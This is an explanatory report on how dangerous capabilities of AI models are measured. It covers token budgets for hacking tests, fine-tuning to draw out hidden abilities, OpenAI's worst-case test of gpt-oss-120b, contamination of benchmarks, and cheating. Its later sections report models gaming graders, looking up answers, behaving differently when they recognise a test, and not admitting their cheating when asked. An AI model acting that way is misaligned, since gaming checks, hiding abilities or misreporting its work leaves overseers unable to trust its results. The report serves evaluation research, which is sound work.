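AISI's hacking results are the clearest case for large token budgets. In its tests with Irregular, a security company, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models had mostly stopped improving well before that point, but since November 2025 the newest ones have benefited from the extra tokens. AISI notes that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a danger threshold.

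An attacker doesn't need particular technical skill to get these gains, according to the UK AI Security Institute. On two simulated networks, it found improvements of up to 59% when it raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million. None of the models in that study levelled off. In the later data that McFadyen and colleagues used, two models did level off on The Last Ones. Sonnet 4.5 probably lacked the ability to get further, while Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

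Larger token budgets also lengthen estimated time horizons. AISI measures a model's time horizon as the length of hacking task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. For the strongest models, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

The higher budget also makes progress look faster, because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. For models released over the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double about every three months.

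The 14-hour figure comes from a fitted curve that extends beyond the tasks in the set, the longest of which takes 12 hours. Only six take eight hours or more. AISI wrote in May 2026 that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were so high that time horizons "become impossible to calculate". The 14-hour figure is therefore better evidence of a large increase in the time horizon than of its exact length.

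A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, also found that a model performed better with a larger token budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026).

### Objections to large budgets

The most serious objection is that a test may give the model help that it wouldn't have in real use. McFadyen and colleagues say that correctness feedback is most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. Hacking often meets this condition, because attackers can tell whether they have gained access. But AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the model starts with a foothold inside. A model that needs twenty noisy attempts to succeed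 there might not get that many against a company that monitors its network.

A high token limit is relatively inexpensive for short hacking tasks. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and every run cost less than $60. Five runs on each of 71 tasks would therefore cost about $3,550, which is little for a government institute and an amount many criminals could afford. Other evaluations cost much more. A single pass through GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks, can cost $2,829 with a leading model, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), and repeated runs multiply that cost.

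Small budgets are still useful for finding out what poorly funded attackers could do. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), the cheap open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% of a set of hacking challenges with a $0.80 spending cap and 86.4% with a $2.10 cap.

Unequal budgets can also make comparisons between models misleading. OpenAI's o3 scored much higher than o1 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, which looked like a huge leap. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the two models were never tested at the same cost, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the model. The blogger joelbkr makes a similar criticism of comparisons with people in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026). On PaperBench, which involves reproducing AI research papers, human experts scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times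 as long.

AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap so that old and new models can be compared, though the cap understates what the new ones can do. If testers instead publish curves of score against token budget over a wide range, readers can compare models at any budget they share and still see the highest score each one reached. At present, readers often can't compare models even at a single budget, because the budget isn't reported. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of results on their benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget.

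### Choosing and reporting a budget

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest computing budgets that give a meaningful result. It considers a budget large enough when increasing it further doesn't expand the set of tasks a model can solve. The minimum will probably differ for each benchmark and each generation of models, since newer models tend to keep improving at larger budgets.

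Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at very small budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests that testers can use the point where the cost per success is lowest to choose a budget.

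Choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success works well for finding the cheapest way to attack, but it can miss much of what a model can do. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of runs that cost $2 each and 40% of longer runs that cost $10 each. Each success costs $10 with the short runs and $25 with the long ones, so an evaluator using this method would choose the short runs and report a success rate of 20% instead of 40%. An attacker with a valuable target would pay the extra $15. For a dangerous-capability test, the budget should depend on what the attacker in the threat model could afford.

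Testers could use much less computing if they could predict the results of long runs from short ones. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, so its total token limit was more than a thousand times as high. However, they also found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. Short runs may therefore show that a model is better than its predecessor, but not whether it can now do something dangerous.

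Another way to save money is to run fewer repeats. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) describes optstop, a free tool that stops repeating a task once the estimated score is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, including mathematics, science questions and writing, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97%. The savings may be smaller for long agent tasks that testers repeat only a few times. Because one rare success can be the most important result in a safety test, the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

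Some researchers want scores to include cost. METR reviews several options, including the cost of reaching a fixed score and the "cost-of-pass", which divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $10 and works 10% of the time, the expected cost of a success is $100. Like the repeated-attempts formula, this calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that someone can recognise the one that worked.

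METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same amount to spend. It suits tasks where people and agents both keep improving as they spend more. The horizon has no finite value if the agent does better at every budget, but testers can then report how many times cheaper the agent is at reaching a fixed score.

Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026) that companies' preparedness frameworks should also account for realistic use of large amounts of computing. What counts as realistic will change as prices fall. Testers can allow for this by publishing the curve in tokens as well as dollars, so that others can recalculate the cost of an attack when today's $60 run costs $6.

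## When is fine-tuning needed to see what a model can do?

A larger token budget doesn't help when a model refuses to do the task. The UK AI Security Institute found refusals in about 30% of the transcripts it reviewed from one model. A better prompt sometimes stops the refusals. When it doesn't, testers can fine-tune the model. They also need to fine-tune it if the attackers they are worried about could do so.

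Fine-tuning takes more access and more work than prompting, and the result is harder to interpret. If a score rises after training, the model may have had the ability all along, or it may have learned it during the training.

### What prompts can miss

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. In a test of translating French words, "imitate a professional translator" is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not. An ability is hidden from a tester if the model possesses it but the tester doesn't know a prompt that brings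 it out.

Refusals are the most obvious reason a model scores below its ability, but an unfamiliar format can also lower its score. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked "What is 2 + 2?", which could correctly reply "4" or "a simple addition problem". A scorer that expects a number will mark the second reply wrong, even though the model can add. Models that have had no training after the main run are especially likely to have this problem with format, which may partly explain why the raw GPT-4 did so much worse than the released version in METR's 2024 experiment.

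Habits from earlier training can also lower a score. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A model may also work as a person would, even when another approach suits it better. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts. Fine-tuning such an agent to copy the experts could remove a habit that helps it.

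### Test versions that don't refuse

Developers deal with refusals by training a separate version of the model to comply with every request. They use this version, often called a "helpful-only" model, only for testing. OpenAI made one from gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it published in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the helpful-only version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept the original model's score on a set of hard science questions. The science score matters because careless training can damage a model's general ability, which would also make the tests understate the risk.

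A model that refuses to answer can score zero on questions it is able to answer. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, but the versions that didn't refuse could answer questions about every stage of the process.

A developer can use one helpful-only version for many tests, which is much more convenient than training a new version for each dangerous task. Redwood Research argues that this works well against reluctance that shows up across many kinds of request, because the training is likely to include some of them. Reluctance that appears only on one rare kind of task could survive, and testers would have to train the model on that task or a very similar one to remove it.

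### Did the training reveal the ability or teach it?

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score on a hacking test from 20% to 60%. If the model already had the ability, a user of the developer's chat service might get the same result with the right prompt. If the training taught the ability, only people who can train the model can use it. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, testers therefore need to know how much of the gain came from ability the model already had. The distinction matters less for a model with public weights, because an attacker can both prompt and fine-tune it, within their budget.

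Scores before and after training don't show whether training taught the model an ability or revealed one it already had, since a model can score 20% before training in either case. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information the model has to take from the training examples. Their measure treats prediction as a form of compression. If a model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, encoding that answer takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a more probable answer takes fewer bits.

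The model predicts each training answer before it trains on it, and the researchers add up the costs. They then subtract what the finished model would pay for the same number of new examples. The result is the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first answer, *n* is the number of training examples, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on examples it hasn't seen.

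Suppose two models both start with a loss of 3 bits per answer and finish at 0.5. The first drops to 0.5 after a single example, so its EDL is 2.5 bits, however many more examples follow. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples. Its loss is on average 1.25 bits per answer above its final level, so its EDL is about 1,250 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had to learn 500 times as much. Memorising the training set doesn't by itself raise EDL. If the answers are random, a model can memorise them without improving on new examples, and its EDL stays near zero.

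When fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has, each extra example adds less information than the one before. The information gained per example can instead rise at first if fine-tuning teaches a new ability, because the model may need several separate pieces of knowledge before it can do the task at all. Learning the answer format can make this difference harder to see, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer, not the words around it.

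They also describe a direct check on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. When they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication in a different notation, the later task needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information and followed the pattern of a revealed ability. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to more tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to unlock a large part of the model's best performance.

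*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) instead limited how much of the model training could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 100 is one in 70 million. That few parameters can store very little new knowledge, so most of what the model needed must already have been there.

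These results make cheap fine-tuning look dangerous, but only for models that already have hidden abilities. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 written solutions from another model brought out substantial reasoning ability in a model with 32 billion parameters. The same method helped the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters only slightly or made them worse. A tester who tried it only on the small versions to save money would have wrongly concluded that it didn't work on this family of models.

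Safety testers can't yet use EDL as a routine check. Its value depends on the training method, so values can be compared only when the method is the same. The analysis also covers only training on example answers. Extending it to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which OpenAI used to train the test versions of gpt-oss-120b, would need further work.

### Models locked with a password

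Testers never know how much ability is left to find in an ordinary model. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, using the model's score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

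For coding and maths, the locked models had 7 billion parameters and mostly imitated a model with 1 billion. Fine-tuning them on a single good example answer, called a demonstration, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that required a long answer. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a single letter contains much less information than a full solution.

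Demonstrations from one area of maths also unlocked other areas, often even when the researchers had locked each area with a different password. This is useful in safety testing, where there may be nobody willing or able to write good demonstrations of the most dangerous tasks. But the researchers recovered much less when they trained a model on a subject in which they had never locked it. Training on harmless tasks may therefore recover little of a model's hidden ability if it only holds back on harmful ones.

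The method was less reliable with poor demonstrations. When a weaker model supplied them, the locked model outperformed that model but remained well below its own hidden ability, and adding more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The problem gets worse as models become more capable than the people and models that supply the demonstrations.

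Testers who can't write a good answer may still be able to recognise one, which is enough for reinforcement learning. The researchers had the locked model attempt problems, kept the best attempts, trained it on those and repeated. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining bugs, as long as the locked model already succeeded fairly often. It worked much less well in maths, where the weak model that the locked model imitated almost never found a correct solution.

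If reinforcement learning doesn't improve a model's performance, that is only weak evidence of inability when the model hardly ever succeeded to begin with. Each round used 640 attempts, so a model that succeeds 10% of the time produces about 64 correct answers to learn from. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 47% chance (1 − 0.999^640) of producing even one correct answer in a round.

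Real hidden abilities may be harder to find than these. The researchers had trained the capable models specifically for the tasks before locking them, so the hidden ability was unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment with a tiny model, they built the lock in from the start of training instead of adding it at the end. Unlocking then took two to four times as much data, though still a small amount. Like all tests based on training, these experiments depend on the model not resisting the training.

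### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b

The best-documented use of fine-tuning in a real release decision is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b. Before then, developers of open-weight models had often reported the rate at which a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker won't use the model as released, so they tried to build the most dangerous version they could in biology and cybersecurity.

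OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who has technical skill, good reinforcement learning software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training software. They first removed the model's refusals, then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was too far from the threshold for extra training to matter.

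The main comparison was with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" danger level. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did no better than o3, it should also be below that level. The table combines the paper's results with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
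| Practical lab knowledge, multiple choice | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two expert scores, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the experts and o3 |
| Professional capture-the-flag tasks | Not measured | About 3 points below o3 |
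| Simulated networks | Not measured | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

The model card, which reports tests of the final release, puts o3 ahead on practical lab knowledge too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests, on which the biology version scored about the same as o3 on average.

Training helped far more in biology than in cybersecurity. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser, and neither helped with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use one in 74% of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. The small improvement on professional tasks was within the margin of error.

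OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-120b extensively to work as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that a small amount of further training helped so little. This fits the explanation that post-training already elicits much of what a model can do on tasks that developers care about. Wallace and colleagues also tried training gpt-oss-120b on another model's successful runs and having it choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

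The hacking result is still a weaker upper bound than it looks. Many of the remaining failures involved bad time management, trouble with tools or giving up too soon, and some of these would count as spurious under METR's guidelines. The scaffold was also simple, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate ones have improved results elsewhere. They also estimated that 367 attempts per task would bring the success rate on professional challenges to 75%. That many attempts may be feasible for an attacker searching public code for flaws, but much less so on a live system.

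The researchers were also unable to test everything in biology. OpenAI had removed some dangerous material from the model's original training data, and the researchers didn't test what an attacker could gain by adding it back. A comparison with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without the same reduction in biology data, suggested that the removal had made little difference to the scores, so an attacker had less reason to expect a quick gain from restoring the data.

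### How the results informed the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either domain. OpenAI also asked whether the release would add to the dangerous abilities already available from open models. On most biology tests, at least one of three Chinese open models scored close to gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had not fine-tuned those models or given them the same tools, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss-120b would add.

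Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights. The later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes more cautiously that the release would do limited net new harm.

The reasoning depends on o3 being a good reference point. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had started to treat another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the threshold was not far above the models under test. The comparison with other open models can also hide gradual increases in capability, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. If ten releases in a row each beat the best existing open model by 2 points, no single release looks important, but together they add 20 points. Two of the three Chinese models came out while OpenAI was still testing, which made its own release look less significant without making it safer. A developer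 therefore also has to compare its model with a fixed threshold.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. METR saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and transcripts from a fine-tuned o4-mini. It did not test gpt-oss-120b or judge whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it removed one reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's request.

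METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI carried out five of the six, by METR's count:

- It checked ProtocolQA for faults and reran the models on a corrected version, because the earlier one had overestimated their performance.
- It added training data that resembled ProtocolQA more closely.
- It showed how scores changed with more computing.
- It spelled out the attacker's assumed skills, data and budget.
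- It separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability.

Two of these concern ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four earlier biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so it seemed especially likely to decide whether a model counted as High. A reviewer suggested leaving it out of the decision because it covers real lab problems imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same information.

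The sixth urgent request was for clear, reasoned criteria for calling a model High. METR considers this only partly done. OpenAI explained why it used ProtocolQA but didn't publish which expert scores a model would have to beat. It told METR it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them.

The published results can be read in different ways. On practical lab knowledge, every model in the comparison beat an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' most common answers, so whether the models passed depends on which score OpenAI uses. In the model card, OpenAI gives a threshold for TroubleshootingBench (the 36.4% in the table) but doesn't explain how it weighs one test against another. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss-120b did no better than o3 on most tests, but they can't check how far either model was from High.

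METR counts eight of 17 recommendations as adopted, but reports that OpenAI counts nine. The difference is probably due to the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as done. According to the model card, which doesn't give a separate figure for METR, OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 urgent ones.

Those totals don't exactly match METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. But METR made only six urgent requests, so six of the other reviewers' five would have to be urgent, which is impossible. OpenAI must have grouped or labelled some of the recommendations differently. The discrepancy is only one or two items, but it shows why a count of adopted recommendations is a poor summary of a review. The one request that METR considered unfinished was also the one outsiders most needed to check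 the result.

### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

Few other developers have published a test like this. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they knew of no other leading open-weight model with reported results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. They also note that thousands of open-weight models fine-tuned to remove safeguards are already public, so an attacker often only needs to download one.

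Expectations may be changing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls worst-case tests of this kind a necessary step before the weights of a leading model become public. It also recommends lower warning thresholds for open-weight models, because the developer can't add safeguards or withdraw the model later. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models, helped write the framework.

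Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, since fine-tuning and running such models takes expertise and a lot of computing power. But one skilled group can fine-tune a model and share it with everyone else, even without intending harm. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model left out the possibility that a biology start-up retrains the model for its own research, using more resources than OpenAI assumed, and then publishes the new weights.

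## How are memorised answers and cheating kept out of the score?

Elicitation guards against scores that are too low. A score can also be too high if the model got the right answer without the ability the test was meant to measure. The model may have seen the answer during training, or found it online during the test. Testers may have tuned the scaffold so closely to the development set that its results there don't carry over to other tasks. Or the model may have exploited a weakness in the scorer.

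### Answers in the training data

Contamination means that test questions or answers appear in a model's training data or in sources it can look up. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, so a test that anyone can read online may end up in the training data. The model can then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out.

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task includes a bug report, the human-written fix, and hidden tests that a correct fix should pass. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

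OpenAI looked for faulty tests in the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct fixes because they required a function name that wasn't in the bug report. Others checked for fixes to problems that weren't in the report.

These flaws made contamination easier to spot, since a model that passes a test with an unstated requirement has probably seen the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the bug report didn't mention, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which later version of the software introduced that setting.

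OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with 15 turns to try different approaches. Each of the three models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID. OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model had memorised, so readers can't work out how much contamination raised the scores.

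The faulty tests alone left little room for honest progress. A model that fixed every bug correctly but failed the 82 flawed tasks would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it still lists results on 484 of the tasks.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that advice later in 2026, after an audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the audit, notes that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done so without memorising them, because some had such incomplete tests that a partial fix could pass.

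### Keeping answers out of training

Benchmark authors can put a marker string, a unique sequence of random characters, in every file of a test. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. This works only if developers cooperate, and it fails when somebody copies a question without the string. It would also have done little to protect SWE-bench, because the bug fixes were public before the benchmark existed.

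A private test set gives stronger protection. For its GDPval benchmark, OpenAI had professionals write new tasks in private and had trained reviewers grade the results. This is expensive, and outsiders can't check private tasks for flaws like those found in SWE-bench.

Testers can also set a date cut-off and include only tasks that appeared after the model's training data ends. If a model scores 70% on older tasks and 45% on newer ones of similar difficulty, it has probably memorised some of the older ones. Some tasks that are new enough for one model will be too old for the next, so benchmarks such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench keep adding fresh ones, as Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*.

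When new tasks are too expensive to write, testers can rewrite existing questions by changing the names, the numbers or the order of the answers. A model that can work out the answers should score about as well on the new version. A large drop suggests that the model had memorised the old wording, provided the rewriting didn't make the questions harder.

### METR's rule for suspicious successes

METR asks testers to collect specific evidence of memorisation before they drop a task. A high score compared with the model's other results is not enough. Examples of such evidence are the model quoting long passages of a known solution, writing a working program in one go when the task normally takes repeated debugging, or scoring highly while its reasoning shows that it doesn't understand the problem. If the evidence suggests that memorisation raised the score significantly, testers remove the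 task and recalculate the weights of the others.

The rule matters because it takes away much of the testers' discretion. Suppose a company's danger threshold is 50% on a set of 20 hacking tasks, and a model solves 11 of them (55%). The testers find three of the successes surprising and drop those tasks as "probably memorised". The model's score is now eight out of 17 (47%), which is below the threshold.

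Throwing out a doubtful success is the cautious choice on a public leaderboard, but in a test for danger it lowers the measured risk and helps the company release its product. A surprising success on a hard task is also what testers should expect when a model has become dangerous.

Outside testers usually can't search the training data, and a model that has memorised a solution may not quote it. METR's rule will therefore leave some memorised successes in the score. In a test for dangerous capabilities, it is probably better to overestimate a model's ability than to underestimate it.

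### Answers found during the test

An agent with internet access can look up the answers. Scale AI, which also tests models, caught models doing this. When it blocked Hugging Face, the site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%, according to NIST's *Background* page on evaluation cheating. The answer may also be inside the test environment. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents found later versions of the code in the project's file history.

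Testers can look for searches that mention the benchmark and check whether the score falls when they remove internet access. The usual remedy is to restrict browsing. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now runs its coding tests fully offline. In hacking tests, it lets agents install software packages and visit approved sites, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

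BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research questions, requires internet access. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered its published scores for Opus 4.6 after an improved check found answers the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic describes this as a case of evaluation awareness, meaning the model recognised it was being tested. A model that recognises a question as part of a known benchmark can look for the benchmark's answers instead of doing the research.

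Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists 11 answers affected by leaked solutions in a setup where several agents worked together. Anthropic blocked the pages that leaked the solutions and reran those questions. The model still got eight of the 11 right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic's original check had missed all 11 answers, and that failure matters more than the small change in the score.

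### Too much practice on the development set

Testers can themselves inflate a score by trying several setups and keeping the best result, which favours lucky setups. The bias grows with the number tried. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, and testers try 40 equally good prompts. The best prompt will score about 55% on average, but it would score only about 40% on a new set of tasks.

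If the development score is much higher than the test score, METR suggests also running a version of the agent that is less closely fitted to the development tasks. If that version does better on the test set, the extra tuning lowered the original agent's test score. A separate test set helps only if testers leave it alone until the final run, because changing the prompt after seeing the test score turns the set into another development set.

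### Exploiting the scorer

A scorer usually checks something simpler than what the testers care about, such as whether a program passes certain tests, so a model can sometimes satisfy the check without doing the intended task. Hamin and Edelman, who work on testing at CAISI, call this grader gaming. They used an AI tool to search the centre's old transcripts for grader gaming and for answers that models had looked up.

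On SWE-bench Verified, 0.2% of runs succeeded by gaming the grader, for example by switching off some checks. The figure was 4.8% on the centre's version of CVE-Bench, where a model has to attack a server through a particular software flaw. Some models instead crashed the server with a generic attack, and the scorer accepted it. Both figures are lower bounds, since the tool probably missed some cases.

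Testers can prevent much of this by resetting the scoring files before they grade a run and by adding checks that the model doesn't know about. Clear rules also help, but strict ones can rule out legitimate work. On CVE-Bench, CAISI had told models not to look up "any additional information" about the flaw, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code. The new rules allow the download, prohibit using published analyses of the flaw, and state that a success by any other route counts as a failure.

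A suspicious action doesn't always affect the score. Shao and colleagues ask whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether the result received credit. They count a score as misleading only if the answer to all three is yes. Where they have a comparison, they measure the inflation as

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended)

where *S*(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and *S*(intended) is the score on the same task without it. In one task, an agent had to design an efficient sorting procedure. It submitted a published design that is known to be optimal, with no sign in the transcript that it had searched for one itself, and got full marks.

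In the paired comparisons, *G* was between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These effects are large, but they come from cases already known to contain a shortcut, so they don't show how much the average benchmark score is inflated.

### The UK institute's cheating report

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that every model it had checked for cheating in its hacking tests had tried to cheat. Its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as a shortcut that breaks the rules or goes outside the scope of the task, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Without being prompted to cheat, the models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the testing software for answers.

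The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that the study covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 475 runs for each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs. That is about 67 runs. These figures count attempts, many of which may have failed. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected those results.

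AISI also tested two easier ways to catch cheating, asking the models afterwards and reading their written reasoning, and neither was reliable. When asked, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Testers therefore have to check the model's actions as well as what it wrote about them.

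More capable models did not cheat more often in AISI's tests, and the institute suspects that training methods matter more than ability. NIST cites an experiment in which more capable models generally did cheat more, but it used deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks. That may explain the difference, since a strong model can solve many ordinary tasks honestly but has to cheat to pass an impossible one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports AISI's suspicion, finding that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate at which models exploited loosely specified tasks.

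Cheating rates now differ widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. A low rate may partly mean that a model recognises tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the blogger peralice (2026), describes a small experiment in which the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark.

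### How many transcripts do testers need to check?

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two ways to find runs in which a model may have cheated. Where scores had no upper limit, METR inspected unusually high ones. When it found cheating in a group of tasks, it read every run in that group and discovered many more attempts, most of which had failed. Where tasks were pass or fail, METR used a second model to look for cheating in the transcripts. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people had to check the results.

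*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many transcripts testers need to sample. If 5% of transcripts contain a violation and an automated scanner catches half of them, each transcript has a 2.5% chance of being flagged. The chance that the scanner flags none of 120 transcripts is 0.975^120, or about 5%, so a clean sample of that size is fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 5%. The paper assumes that human readers would catch 80% of violations, so they would need to read only about 75 transcripts.

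Ruling out rarer cheating takes far more transcripts. By the same calculation, ruling out a rate of 0.3% with that scanner would take about 2,000. The scanners' accuracy also varied a lot between benchmarks, so on a new test a scanner may catch fewer than the assumed half of all violations.

### When elicitation encourages cheating

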